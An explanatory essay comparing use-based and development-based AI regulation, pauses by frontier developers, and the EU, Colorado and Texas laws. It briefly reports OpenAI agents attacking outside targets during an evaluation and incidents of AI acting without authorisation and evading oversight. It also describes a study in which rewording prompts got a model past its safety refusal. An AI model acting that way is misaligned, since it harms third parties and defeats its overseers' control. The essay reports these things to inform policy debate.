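# Whether to regulate AI's uses or its development, and whether companies can be relied on to stop unsafe work

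## What is being argued about, and what can a rule be aimed at?

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) must decide whether to regulate what people do with it, such as screening job applicants, or how companies build the most capable systems. They must also decide who can stop development when it becomes unsafe. In September 2026, industry leaders publicly disagreed about both questions. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said lawmakers should regulate products and leave the underlying technology alone. He leaves it to each developer to decide when to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked the leading companies to slow down together, with government support. Critics of both men want a law. Senator Bernie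 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that same month to ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and to pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### One model, from training to the emergency department

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that can write code, summarise documents and hold a conversation. A hospital later uses it for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by how urgently they need care. If the model is among the most capable of its day, it is a frontier model and the company is a frontier developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States and put the cost of their systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

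The developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text until it gets good at predicting the next fragment of a word (pretraining), then adjusts its behaviour with further training, partly by rewarding good answers. Throughout, the developer controls the data, the hardware, the staff and the decision to carry on. No hospital or patient is involved yet, but people can still be harmed less directly. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a foreign government steals a valuable algorithm from a careless developer and builds a powerful system of its own. The model may also acquire a tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend, known as misalignment, which its eventual users will have little ability to detect. At this stage, a rule can apply to very large training runs or to the companies that carry them out, but a rule about medical software has nothing to apply to.

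The developer also tests the model, sometimes with outsiders watching. Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that Anthropic has promised such access. Testing an agent, meaning a model that acts on a computer by itself, involves giving it tools and a goal. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents responded to an evaluation by attacking outside targets unrelated to their task. Testing may therefore harm people who have never heard of the model. Rules on how developers secure their tests could apply at this stage, as could the ordinary law of damages, but rules for hospitals still could not.

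The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer still has sole control of the model and uses it for its own work. Staff might use it to write software or help design its successor before any customer has access. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a powerful model to make money on the financial markets, where the danger would depend partly on the company's other systems and personnel. They also imagine a misaligned model that helps to build new models, or that monitors the company's own cybersecurity, so that one fault spreads to later systems. Some use-based rules could apply at this stage. A rule on AI trading, for example, could cover the developer as it would any bank. It is harder to see which use-based rule would cover a model that does research on models, unless lawmakers declared AI research a regulated use, which would largely remove the distinction between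 regulating uses and regulating development.

When a developer releases a model, it gives up part of its control. It still chooses who gets access and with what safeguards, but customers now choose the tasks, and the people at risk include anyone a malicious customer decides to attack. A government could require a check at this point. Earlier in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain size for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and that the government have the power to block a model that fails.

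In the hospital example, a software firm builds the model into a tool that reads the nurses' notes and proposes an order for the queue. The hospital decides whether to buy the tool and how far its staff should rely on it. Patients are at risk if the tool places them too far down the list. Healthcare already has its own regulations, as Huang points out. A Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have added to them. It applied to AI systems whose decisions could have a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as healthcare, and it would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users other than small businesses. The hospital, the software firm and the original developer might each have had to write documents about the same tool.

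### Three kinds of target

Use-based regulation sets rules according to what somebody does with an AI system. The triage tool comes under such rules because it sorts patients, regardless of how the developer trained the underlying model. HB 1709 would have covered a simple program built for one job as well as a frontier model.

Model-based regulation applies rules to a model because of some property of the model, usually its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, originally set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). An amendment added a second condition, that the computing had cost at least $100 million. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. As Ball and Ramakrishnan explain, most of the bill's supporters treated that number as a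 rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. The rules would apply to a model that met the conditions whether it was used in a hospital or never used at all.

Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of some property of that company, such as its spending or revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach, offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in a calendar year. Lawfare describes measures that apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and adds that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. Entity-based rules can cover matters that involve no particular model, such as how the company vets new employees.

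All three definitions concern the trigger, the fact that brings somebody under the law. The duties the law then imposes are a separate choice, though people often confuse the two. A statute could cover developers above a compute threshold and then impose duties on everything risky they do. The trigger also doesn't determine how strict the duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave that open, so a supporter of entity-based regulation may want anything from a disclosure form to a licence.

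Huang's word "products" does not exactly match any of the three. It plainly includes the triage tool, but it is less clear what it implies for a chatbot that the developer sells directly to the public, since that is both a product and a frontier model.

### Before the harm or after it

Rules also differ in when they apply. Some apply before any harm occurs, such as a requirement that the hospital write an impact assessment before it switches the tool on, or that the model pass a test before release. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, applies afterwards. Suppose the tool ranks a man with a heart attack below a man with a sprained ankle, and the man with the heart attack dies in the waiting room. If his family sues, a court may have to divide the blame among the hospital, the software firm and the developer. Liability can still affect what companies do beforehand, because a company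 that expects to pay for carelessness has a reason to take care. But the strength of that incentive depends on the company's own estimate of what it might owe.

A single law can set requirements in advance and impose liability after harm. SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans, and it would have let California's attorney general seek damages if a developer's failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Fines differ from damages because a company can owe them for breaking a rule even if nobody was hurt. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's page of proposals, asks for civil penalties that are tied to a developer's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

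Amodei wants both liability and rules that apply before harm occurs. In a passage from his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that complying with an AI statute should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that the threat of lawsuits is not enough by itself. Huang puts more weight on existing law, including the civil and criminal liability a developer would face if its experiments escaped.

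Huang and Amodei both compare AI to aircraft, and they agree on the need for testing. Huang says that a manufacturer does not release an airplane engine until it has tested it properly, which leaves the maker to judge the result. Amodei wants a public agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (the American regulator of air safety), that could overrule the maker.

### Four things a company can pause

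The word "pause" causes a lot of confusion in this debate because a developer can stop at least four activities, and stopping one doesn't necessarily affect the others.

A developer can pause training by interrupting a run or delaying its start. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, into January, as the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Anthropic* (2026). A developer can also pause testing, which makes sense when the tests endanger outsiders, though if it keeps training without testing, it will know less and less about what it is making. It can pause internal deployment. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Finally, a developer can pause release by keeping a finished model from customers.

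A pause in release is the easiest of these for outsiders to see, but it lets the most development continue. A company could withhold a model from the public and still use it around the clock to build the next one. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, came close to recommending this when he endorsed Amodei's September call. He added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, would pause advanced development as a whole.

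Amodei himself avoids the word "pause". His September essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and also describes what Anthropic had done voluntarily, including a six-week delay to one training run. These positions are consistent if "pause" means an open-ended stop to the whole field. But the delay was a pause in training in the ordinary sense, and a reader who saw only the quotation would not guess that it had happened.

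### Two disputes, and who holds which position

What the law should target and who should be able to stop unsafe work are separate questions. Somebody could want the agencies that already oversee hospitals and banks to handle day-to-day AI regulation, and also want the government to hold a reserve power to halt a training run that has gone wrong. That power would be a rule about development, so this person could not also say that law should deal *only* with uses. Senator Marsha Blackburn has taken up half of this position. The law firm Mintz (2025) summarised her view as that lawmakers must regulate AI by how it is used, "not just the specific technology", which leaves room for a power to halt training but does not call for one.

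The reverse combination, stricter law on development and lighter law on some uses, has a clearer history. In 2025 Anthropic supported state laws in California and New York that apply to developers. As Amodei describes the approach, these laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Such rules regulate development but leave the decision to stop with the company. By 2026 Amodei had concluded that disclosure was no longer enough for frontier models, and he favors stricter law on development. He also worries that regulators will be too slow in handling what people make using AI, especially new drugs, so he favors lighter law on uses in some fields.

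Some proposals in Congress fall between the two answers on whether companies can be relied on to stop unsafe work. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) mentions lawmakers who want certain companies to preserve a "kill switch" for use in a breach. Such a duty would ensure that a developer can stop its systems, but would leave open who gives the order.

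| Main target of law | Who can stop unsafe work | A holder of the position |
|---|---|---|
| Uses and products | The developer | Huang in 2026 (Stanciuc) |
| Uses and products | Government, including a power to halt training | No clear holder |
| Development | The developer, with a duty to disclose | Anthropic in 2025 (Amodei) |
| Development | Government, by blocking release | Anthropic in 2026 (Anthropic) |
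| Development | Government, by pausing advanced development | Sanders and Casar (Common Dreams) |

Huang's row is the least certain. He told the New York Times interviewer Ezra Klein that if developers really cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*). He did not say who "we" are, but his other remarks suggest he means the companies themselves. In Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*, he says that no new laws are needed, and that a company whose AI development is becoming uncontrollable should pause, fix the problem and then continue. If he does mean the companies, a developer that wrongly believes its experiments are under control would keep going.

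## Why regulate the uses of AI and not the technology?

Huang presented his case for regulating products on 17 September 2026 at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles had gathered executives from Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The King asked them whether the world needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late", according to The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026). Huang told journalists that social media is a product, whereas AI is a technology that many products rely on. Stanciuc reports that he blamed AI's current security problems on products that weren't ready for release. His remedy was strict testing in sealed laboratories, or "good old-fashioned engineering". He saw no difference between AI and a car or an airplane engine in this respect. If some use of AI goes wrong and needs a new law, he would add one to the existing laws.

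In his speech that day, Huang said that developers with an unsafe product should "hold it back and keep engineering". He told broadcasters that companies should go as fast as they can "but no faster than that", according to CNA's *King Charles warns AI leaders of 'existential dangers'*. Elsewhere he called safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. So Huang agrees with people who want rules on development that safety depends on what developers do before release, but he disagrees with them about whether the law should apply at that stage. In December 2026, Nvidia and other firms agreed to the "Dumfries House Principles", one of which is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, according to LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after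 roundtable with King*. That principle is about development, but it is much weaker than a law.

The American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually called a16z, has made the same argument at greater length. Perault (2025) wrote in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have long regulated how people use technology, not how engineers make it. No single law governs how computers are built, but a person who uses one to commit a crime is still held responsible. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) made the same case to the White House in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*. Martin Casado, who leads the firm's infrastructure investing, and two of them argued on an a16z podcast, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, that policymakers should concentrate on harmful uses until they better understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people could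 already do without it. Their position therefore depends on evidence that could change.

Two well-known computer scientists had already taken this side. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said he was "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology" in The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he told a US Senate committee that AI was as foundational as the microprocessor or the internet, and that people would use it for good and bad, as they do every technology. He also welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Such standards would probably have to cover the models themselves. Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain, gave the argument its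 most useful analogy by comparing AI to the electric motor.

All of these people have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training, publishes its own models and owns Hugging Face, a site that distributes other people's models. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and Ng runs an AI investment fund. Their opponents have interests too. As CNA notes, Amodei's call for a slowdown led to a debate about whether some executives want rules that would preserve their lead. These interests don't determine whether the argument is right. It relies on several separate claims, some much stronger than others.

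### Motors, blenders and bombs

The first claim is that harm depends on context. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Ng calls the electric motor a technology, and a blender or electric car that contains one an application. Regulators can list what might go wrong with a blender but not with motors in general, because motors go into too many things. Ng uses the comparison to argue against rules based on a model's size. He concedes that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but says either could run a dangerous medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, just as a small model can give bad medical advice.

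The following year, writing in TIME against California's SB 1047, he used the comparison to argue that a law puts manufacturers in an impossible position if it holds them responsible for what others do with their products. A motor manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will put its motors in a guided bomb, he wrote, and a pencil manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will write something illegal with its pencils. Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, replied that people take it for granted that makers of cars, airplanes and medicines can face liability, and that the bill reserved such lawsuits for extreme cases. The bill required reasonable care, which a manufacturer can take without guaranteeing how its customers will behave.

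Ng is right that context matters for the triage tool and most other applications. The same model might be harmless when it summarises a hospital newsletter and lethal when it ranks heart attacks. But his definition of technology includes an AI system in a company's datacenter, "subject to testing and experimentation", before any user can reach it. Unlike a motor on a test bench, such a system can affect things outside the test. OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets during an evaluation, when they were still technology by Ng's definition and had no application to regulate.

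Ng did consider the possibility that an AI system might cause a catastrophe without a malicious user, and he tried to put a number on it. His method was to list the steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply:

- a leading system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000);
- other leading AI systems fail to notice or stop it (less than 1 in 100);
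- it gains the ability to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100).

The product is 1 in 10 million over a century. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, and asked for more rigorous versions. He supported the first figure by saying that advanced systems were already smart enough to know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. That reason looks weaker since September 2026, when OpenAI reported six incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour, including acting without authorisation and evading oversight, as The Korea Times notes. None of them came close to extinction, so they don't refute Ng's estimate, but they show that a system can have the information it needs about what people want and still act against it. The calculation also leaves out smaller disasters, many of which a government would want to prevent.

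Ng hasn't changed his mind. That same month he called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry should work on practical engineering problems such as improving testing and safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable.

### What sector regulators know

Supporters of use-based regulation also say that the right regulators already exist. A health regulator understands what happens to a patient who waits too long, and a banking regulator knows what an unfair loan looks like. A new AI agency would have to learn all of this, which is a good reason to leave the triage tool to the people who already oversee hospitals.

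It is less clear that sector regulators understand AI. Perault concedes that prosecutors may need technical training before they can build cases about its misuse. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* asks Congress to give enforcement agencies more money, staff and technical expertise. Ng similarly said that the agencies he wanted to study catastrophic risks would struggle to hire AI engineers at government salaries. So the claim is that sector regulators know their sectors, and that someone will have to fund any AI expertise they lack.

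Some models also have no obvious sector. A general chatbot may give medical advice, legal advice and homework help. Ng wanted stricter rules for applications that reach more people, just as the American workplace safety agency requires more of large employers than of small ones. He considered a generative AI company that chats with 100 million users much riskier than a research project with 100. But a rule that applies to a chatbot because it has 100 million users depends on the size of the service rather than on any particular use.

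a16z goes further in the same roadmap. It suggests that a federal office could test models for national security capabilities, such as helping with chemical or biological attacks or evading human control. It would accept a short disclosure from developers of base models (general-purpose models on which others build), covering matters such as who built the model and what its intended uses are, with an exemption for less powerful ones. It also wants Congress, and not the states, to take the lead in regulating model development. These are light duties, and the testing would inform policy without necessarily blocking a release. Still, a test for evading human control is a test of a model, and an exemption for less powerful models is a model-based trigger. The firm's slogan is stricter than its programme.

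### The trouble with defining AI

On the podcast, Casado and his colleagues argued that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete, because even the meaning of "AI" keeps shifting. They have a point, since Ng's description of AI for the Senate would cover a spreadsheet. He described it as "a large class of software that helps to make decisions", often by processing data with mathematical equations, though he wasn't drafting a statute.

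A law about AI in hiring needs a definition of AI as much as a law about AI development does. Only laws that never mention AI, such as a ban on discrimination by any method, avoid this problem entirely. The difficulty of defining AI is a much better argument for the "technology-neutral" policy a16z asks for than for a new statute on AI uses.

A law on development can partly avoid this problem because regulators can count arithmetic operations or dollars without settling what intelligence is. Either number may be a poor guide to danger, and measuring "spending on AI research" still depends on what counts as AI. But these objections concern accuracy, not whether anyone can write the definition.

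### Startups and open models

Perault's main practical objection is that compliance costs burden small companies most. A large developer can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law, while some startups, as Ramaswamy and colleagues point out, have no lawyer. If rules drive startups out of the market, consumers have fewer products to choose from. LeCun similarly told the Financial Times that early regulation would stifle competition, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*.

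How much this matters depends on whom the law covers. A rule for every developer, however small, could do the damage Perault describes, but one that covered only companies spending at least $1 billion a year on AI research would exempt almost every startup. Perault also lists other obstacles to building a competitive model, including the need for enormous computing resources and scarce talent. The cost of a safety plan is unlikely to stop a company that must already find hundreds of millions of dollars for training. Use-based laws also create paperwork, often for far more businesses, since many more companies use AI than train frontier models.

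Open models are a harder case. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, modify and run the model. LeCun told the Senate that this lets outside researchers find and fix vulnerabilities, and that the internet runs on open-source software such as Linux. He added that not every model should be open. In a post reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he warned fellow researchers that if their campaign against open research succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI." Casado and his colleagues say that legal uncertainty is already discouraging open releases in the United States and pushing researchers towards Chinese models.

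A developer that has published its weights can't watch what people do with them or take them back, so a legal duty to prevent misuse would be close to a ban on publishing. But if developers have no duty at all, authorities have to find each person who misuses a copy, who may be in another country. Anyone who can rent the computing power can already download versions of leading Chinese open models with the safeguards removed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. Security researchers use these versions to look for weaknesses, and criminals can use them too. Huang's written statement to the Senate in December 2026 defended open models, but said that both open and closed AI should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards". The developer of an open model has to do most of that work before release.

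### Fraud is still fraud

Finally, Perault claims that wrongdoing is already illegal whatever tool is used. If somebody kills with a hammer, the law punishes the killer and doesn't create separate rules for hammer manufacturers. Likewise, fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. This is true and worth repeating, because defendants will try to blame the software.

But the claim assumes that there is a wrongdoer. When someone uses a model to rob a bank, there is a person to prosecute. When a model does something during a test that nobody asked it to do, someone may have been negligent, but there is no criminal in the usual sense. Even deliberate abuse has sometimes needed new law. In TIME, Ng's example of successful regulation was the Defiance Act, which the Senate passed unanimously in July 2024 to combat sexual deepfakes made without consent. The example supports his view that lawmakers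 should target applications, but not the view that they already have. On the choice between regulating uses and regulating development, the hammer analogy shows only that punishing users is necessary, which hardly anyone disputes.

### Why a test score can't certify a model

A more technical argument for regulating uses comes from people with no obvious stake in lighter rules for developers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators can't certify a model by testing it before release, because they can't tell from a good score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) how the model will behave afterwards.

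Testing a large AI model differs from crash-testing a car. If a car withstands a crash at 100 kilometres an hour, engineers expect it to withstand one at 60, because they understand how speed and construction determine the damage. Nobody has a comparable theory for large AI models. A model may pass a test by relying on an accidental pattern in the questions, then fail when the pattern is missing. Regulators don't know which changes to the questions would affect the result, so they can't say how far it applies beyond the exact questions in the test.

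To show how fragile the scores are, the researchers took 160 test cases from AIRBench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse. They reworded the instructions around each request in 20 ways, leaving the request itself unchanged, and gave every version to 11 models. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the 35,200 responses. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5 percent between wordings, and Mixtral 8x7B's varied by as much as 20 percent. Qwen2-7B refused to explain how to smuggle cocaine into the United States after one opening line but explained it after another.

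The experiment is narrower than the conclusion. The models had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), and none was a frontier model when the paper appeared. A median of 11 out of 45 pairs of wordings, only about a quarter, produced statistically significant differences. (Twenty wordings make 190 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain why it counts 45.) Frontier models might be less sensitive to rewording, or they might fail in ways that rewording doesn't reveal. But whatever the size of the effect, passing a test is weak evidence that a model is safe without a theory of why it behaves as it does.

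A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon during a test, the regulator knows it can, however it responds to other wordings. Tests can therefore justify blocking a model even if they can't justify certifying one. The paper also creates a problem for Huang's comparison with airplane engines. If Stanovsky and colleagues are right, developers can't yet test a model the way they would test an engine, and Huang's approach needs such tests as much as a licensing agency does.

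One proposal sorts applications into two tiers by risk, without using benchmark scores. High-risk applications, such as medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and legal decisions, would need a human overseer and audits of how the system behaves in use. Researchers would have to design the controls so that the overseer stays engaged and doesn't just approve everything. Lower-risk applications, such as summarising documents or generating images, would need warnings and disclaimers, similar to the labels that American law requires on hazardous household substances. Officials would assign each application to a tier and wouldn't have to follow changes inside the models.

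This would suit the triage tool well. A nurse would check the order of the queue, and auditors would look at real patients rather than test questions. It suits a general chatbot less well. The paper's most alarming examples, including advice on suicide, are answers to requests anyone might type into a chatbot, yet chatbots appear in neither list of examples. Officials could put them in the lower tier, where the remedy is a disclaimer, or in the upper tier, where somebody would have to oversee millions of private conversations.

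### Does law govern uses and leave things alone?

Perault says use-based regulation is the historical norm, and internet protocols are his best example. These are the shared rules that let computers exchange data (TCP/IP), load web pages (HTTP) and send email (SMTP). American law placed no duties on their developers. It applied to the websites, companies and users that came later, and the internet flourished.

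Ordinary computers mostly fit the claim as well. Manufacturers must limit the radio interference their machines give off, but laptops don't need a regulator's approval on the grounds that their owners might commit fraud with them. Encryption, which comes up in the a16z podcast, fits less well. The United States once regulated the technology itself, treating strong encryption software as a munition for export purposes regardless of who wanted it, but had dropped most of those controls by 2000.

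Genetically modified organisms provide a closer parallel to AI, because people feared the technology before it had many uses. In 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight among the existing food, agriculture and environmental agencies. The agencies were to judge a product by its characteristics, not by whether genetic engineering had produced it. Huang recommends nearly the same approach for AI. In practice, the agriculture department did not fully follow this principle, since its rules applied when developers had used genetic material from a plant pest, which is partly a question of how they made the plant.

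Since 1990, the European Union has instead regulated modified organisms according to the technique that altered their genes, requiring authorisation before anyone releases one. Two crops with the same resistance to a weedkiller can therefore face different rules if one came from conventional breeding. Rules based on technique can also become outdated, as Casado and his colleagues would predict. In 2018, the EU's highest court had to decide whether definitions written before modern gene editing covered it, and ruled that they did.

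Huang's airplane engine example fits his argument even less well. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an engine's design separately from the aircraft's. The manufacturer must show, for instance, that the casing will contain a fan blade that snaps off at full speed. The agency also approves the manufacturer's production system. The law therefore regulates a component's design and manufacture before it carries any passengers. A supporter of use-based regulation could fairly point out that these rules apply only because the engine is meant for flying, and that a blender motor needs no such certificate. But regulating a use may still require regulators to examine the technology itself in detail.

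The same reply doesn't work for dangerous pathogens and nuclear material. An American laboratory must register with the government before keeping anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus, and the people with access must pass a security check. A company needs a licence to possess plutonium or enriched uranium, and the security requirements grow with the quantity. These rules apply even when the purpose is harmless, such as developing a vaccine. The US government also controls exports of Nvidia's own advanced AI chips, the subject of the hearing in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

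Ng would not accept pathogens or plutonium as models for AI. He told the Senate that AI helps people make better decisions while nuclear weapons blow up cities, and that governments should regulate weapons and biological products, not motors. He could also use these examples to support his view, since a chatbot that explains how to grow anthrax is less dangerous if the law keeps anthrax locked up. But that argument applies only to dangers that require a scarce physical material, and a cyberattack requires none.

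So the historical claim is false as a general rule. Governments have often controlled things directly, and they seem to do so when a thing can cause grave harm without anybody choosing a harmful use. Plutonium and anthrax can kill through an accident or a theft, and no fine will repair the damage. Passengers can't see a crack in an engine, and a faulty design puts the same fault into every aircraft that uses it. These things also have few makers or holders, so inspectors know where to go. By contrast, a protocol does nothing until somebody builds on it, and the sender of a fraudulent email is a much better target for the law than the inventor of email. Governments adopted opposite rules for genetically modified organisms because they disagreed about whether the technique itself added any danger.

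Frontier models are like engines: a handful of companies make them, and one flaw can reach every product built on them. Once a developer publishes the weights, the model is more like encryption software, which spread too easily for export controls to work. Regulators still have no measurement that predicts a model's danger as reliably as the quantity of plutonium predicts whether someone could build a bomb.

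## What has happened where laws do regulate uses?

Several governments have now tried use-based regulation, which its supporters present as the lighter option. The two broadest attempts have not yet governed any decisions. The European Union postponed the main duties in its AI Act days before they would have started, and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect. New York City's law is much narrower. It covers only software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, but it has been in force since July 2023, so it is the best place to see what such a law does in practice.

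### The EU's list of risky uses

The AI Act became law in 2024. Apart from its outright bans, its strictest rules on uses apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, one of which is based on product safety law. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Toys and medical devices are examples of such products.

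The other route is a list of uses, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Each area includes particular purposes, such as catching students who cheat in exams or pricing health insurance. One is "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", so the list would cover the hospital's tool. The European Commission points out that the list can grow without a whole new law. The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

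Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The triage tool's provider is the software firm. It must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, and make sure the tool is accurate, robust and secure. The tool must keep logs and allow a person to oversee it. The firm must then assess the tool against these requirements and register it in an EU database.

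The hospital has fewer duties as the user. It must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the tool, check that the data it enters are relevant, keep the logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. A public hospital must also assess the tool's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

A provider may decide that its system isn't high-risk even though the use is on the list, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's copy of the provisions, the provider must then write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system anyway, and show the reasons to the authorities if they ask.

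None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The delay arose because the Act specifies the required results and leaves most of the technical detail to standards bodies. The software firm must make its triage tool accurate enough, but without a standard it can't be sure which measurement would satisfy an inspector. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities and the bodies that assess products. In November 2025 the Commission warned that these delays could significantly raise compliance costs, according to a document from the Council of the EU. The Commission also missed its deadline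 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* quotes one official as saying, "These standards are not ready." The previous summer, Commission representatives had promised to keep to the timetable.

In the preamble to the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators conceded that the late standards and authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". This failure of preparation doesn't show that triage or hiring was the wrong thing to regulate. A licence for frontier models would need standards too, but a law that covers eight areas of life needs a great many, along with officials in every member state who can apply them. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support tools. The final law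 has fixed dates instead, so the same problem could return in 2027.

### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado's 2024 law took a similar approach, and its supporters billed it as the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. It covered high-risk systems that influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. Developers and users would have had a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by such a system, and users would also have had to carry out impact assessments. Legislators delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing it.

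The new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It keeps duties of transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). These duties apply when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster (2026), it still applies broadly to AI in important decisions. So Colorado mainly cut what businesses must do, while continuing to regulate many of the same uses.

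The repeal is good evidence that a broad use-based law is hard to defend politically, but it doesn't show that the original law cost too much. That law never applied to anyone, so there is no record of its costs or of any job applicant it protected. Goodwin attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which were also reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to displace state AI laws and the EU's own delay. According to Lowenstein Sandler, a federal lawsuit and criticism from industry added pressure, and the state's attorney general had already said he would not enforce the original law that summer.

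### Does a job advertisement need an impact assessment?

Texas never passed HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments. The sponsor replaced it in March 2025 with a narrower bill, HB 149, which became law that June and took effect on 1 January 2026. HB 149 mainly prohibits building or using AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. It doesn't require private businesses to write impact assessments.

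Ball and Ramakrishnan used the failed bill to show how much a use-based law can cover. They imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The bill treated employment as a high-risk area and defined a "decision" as anything that could materially affect a person's access to an opportunity, including the small choices that lead to the final one. The social media company's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, and so who can apply. The business has therefore arguably used AI to make an employment decision, and would plausibly have to produce a risk management plan and an impact assessment for posting the advertisement. The same might be true of an employer who used a chatbot to draft the job description, if the draft differed meaningfully from what the employer would otherwise have written.

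The example is flawed because the bill exempted users that counted as small businesses under the federal definition, as Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves mention a few paragraphs earlier. A corner shop would probably have had no obligations under it, so the argument works only for a larger employer. The argument also depends on courts reading the definition literally. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a judge might find the result absurd, but say that employers would have had to rely on a judge doing so.

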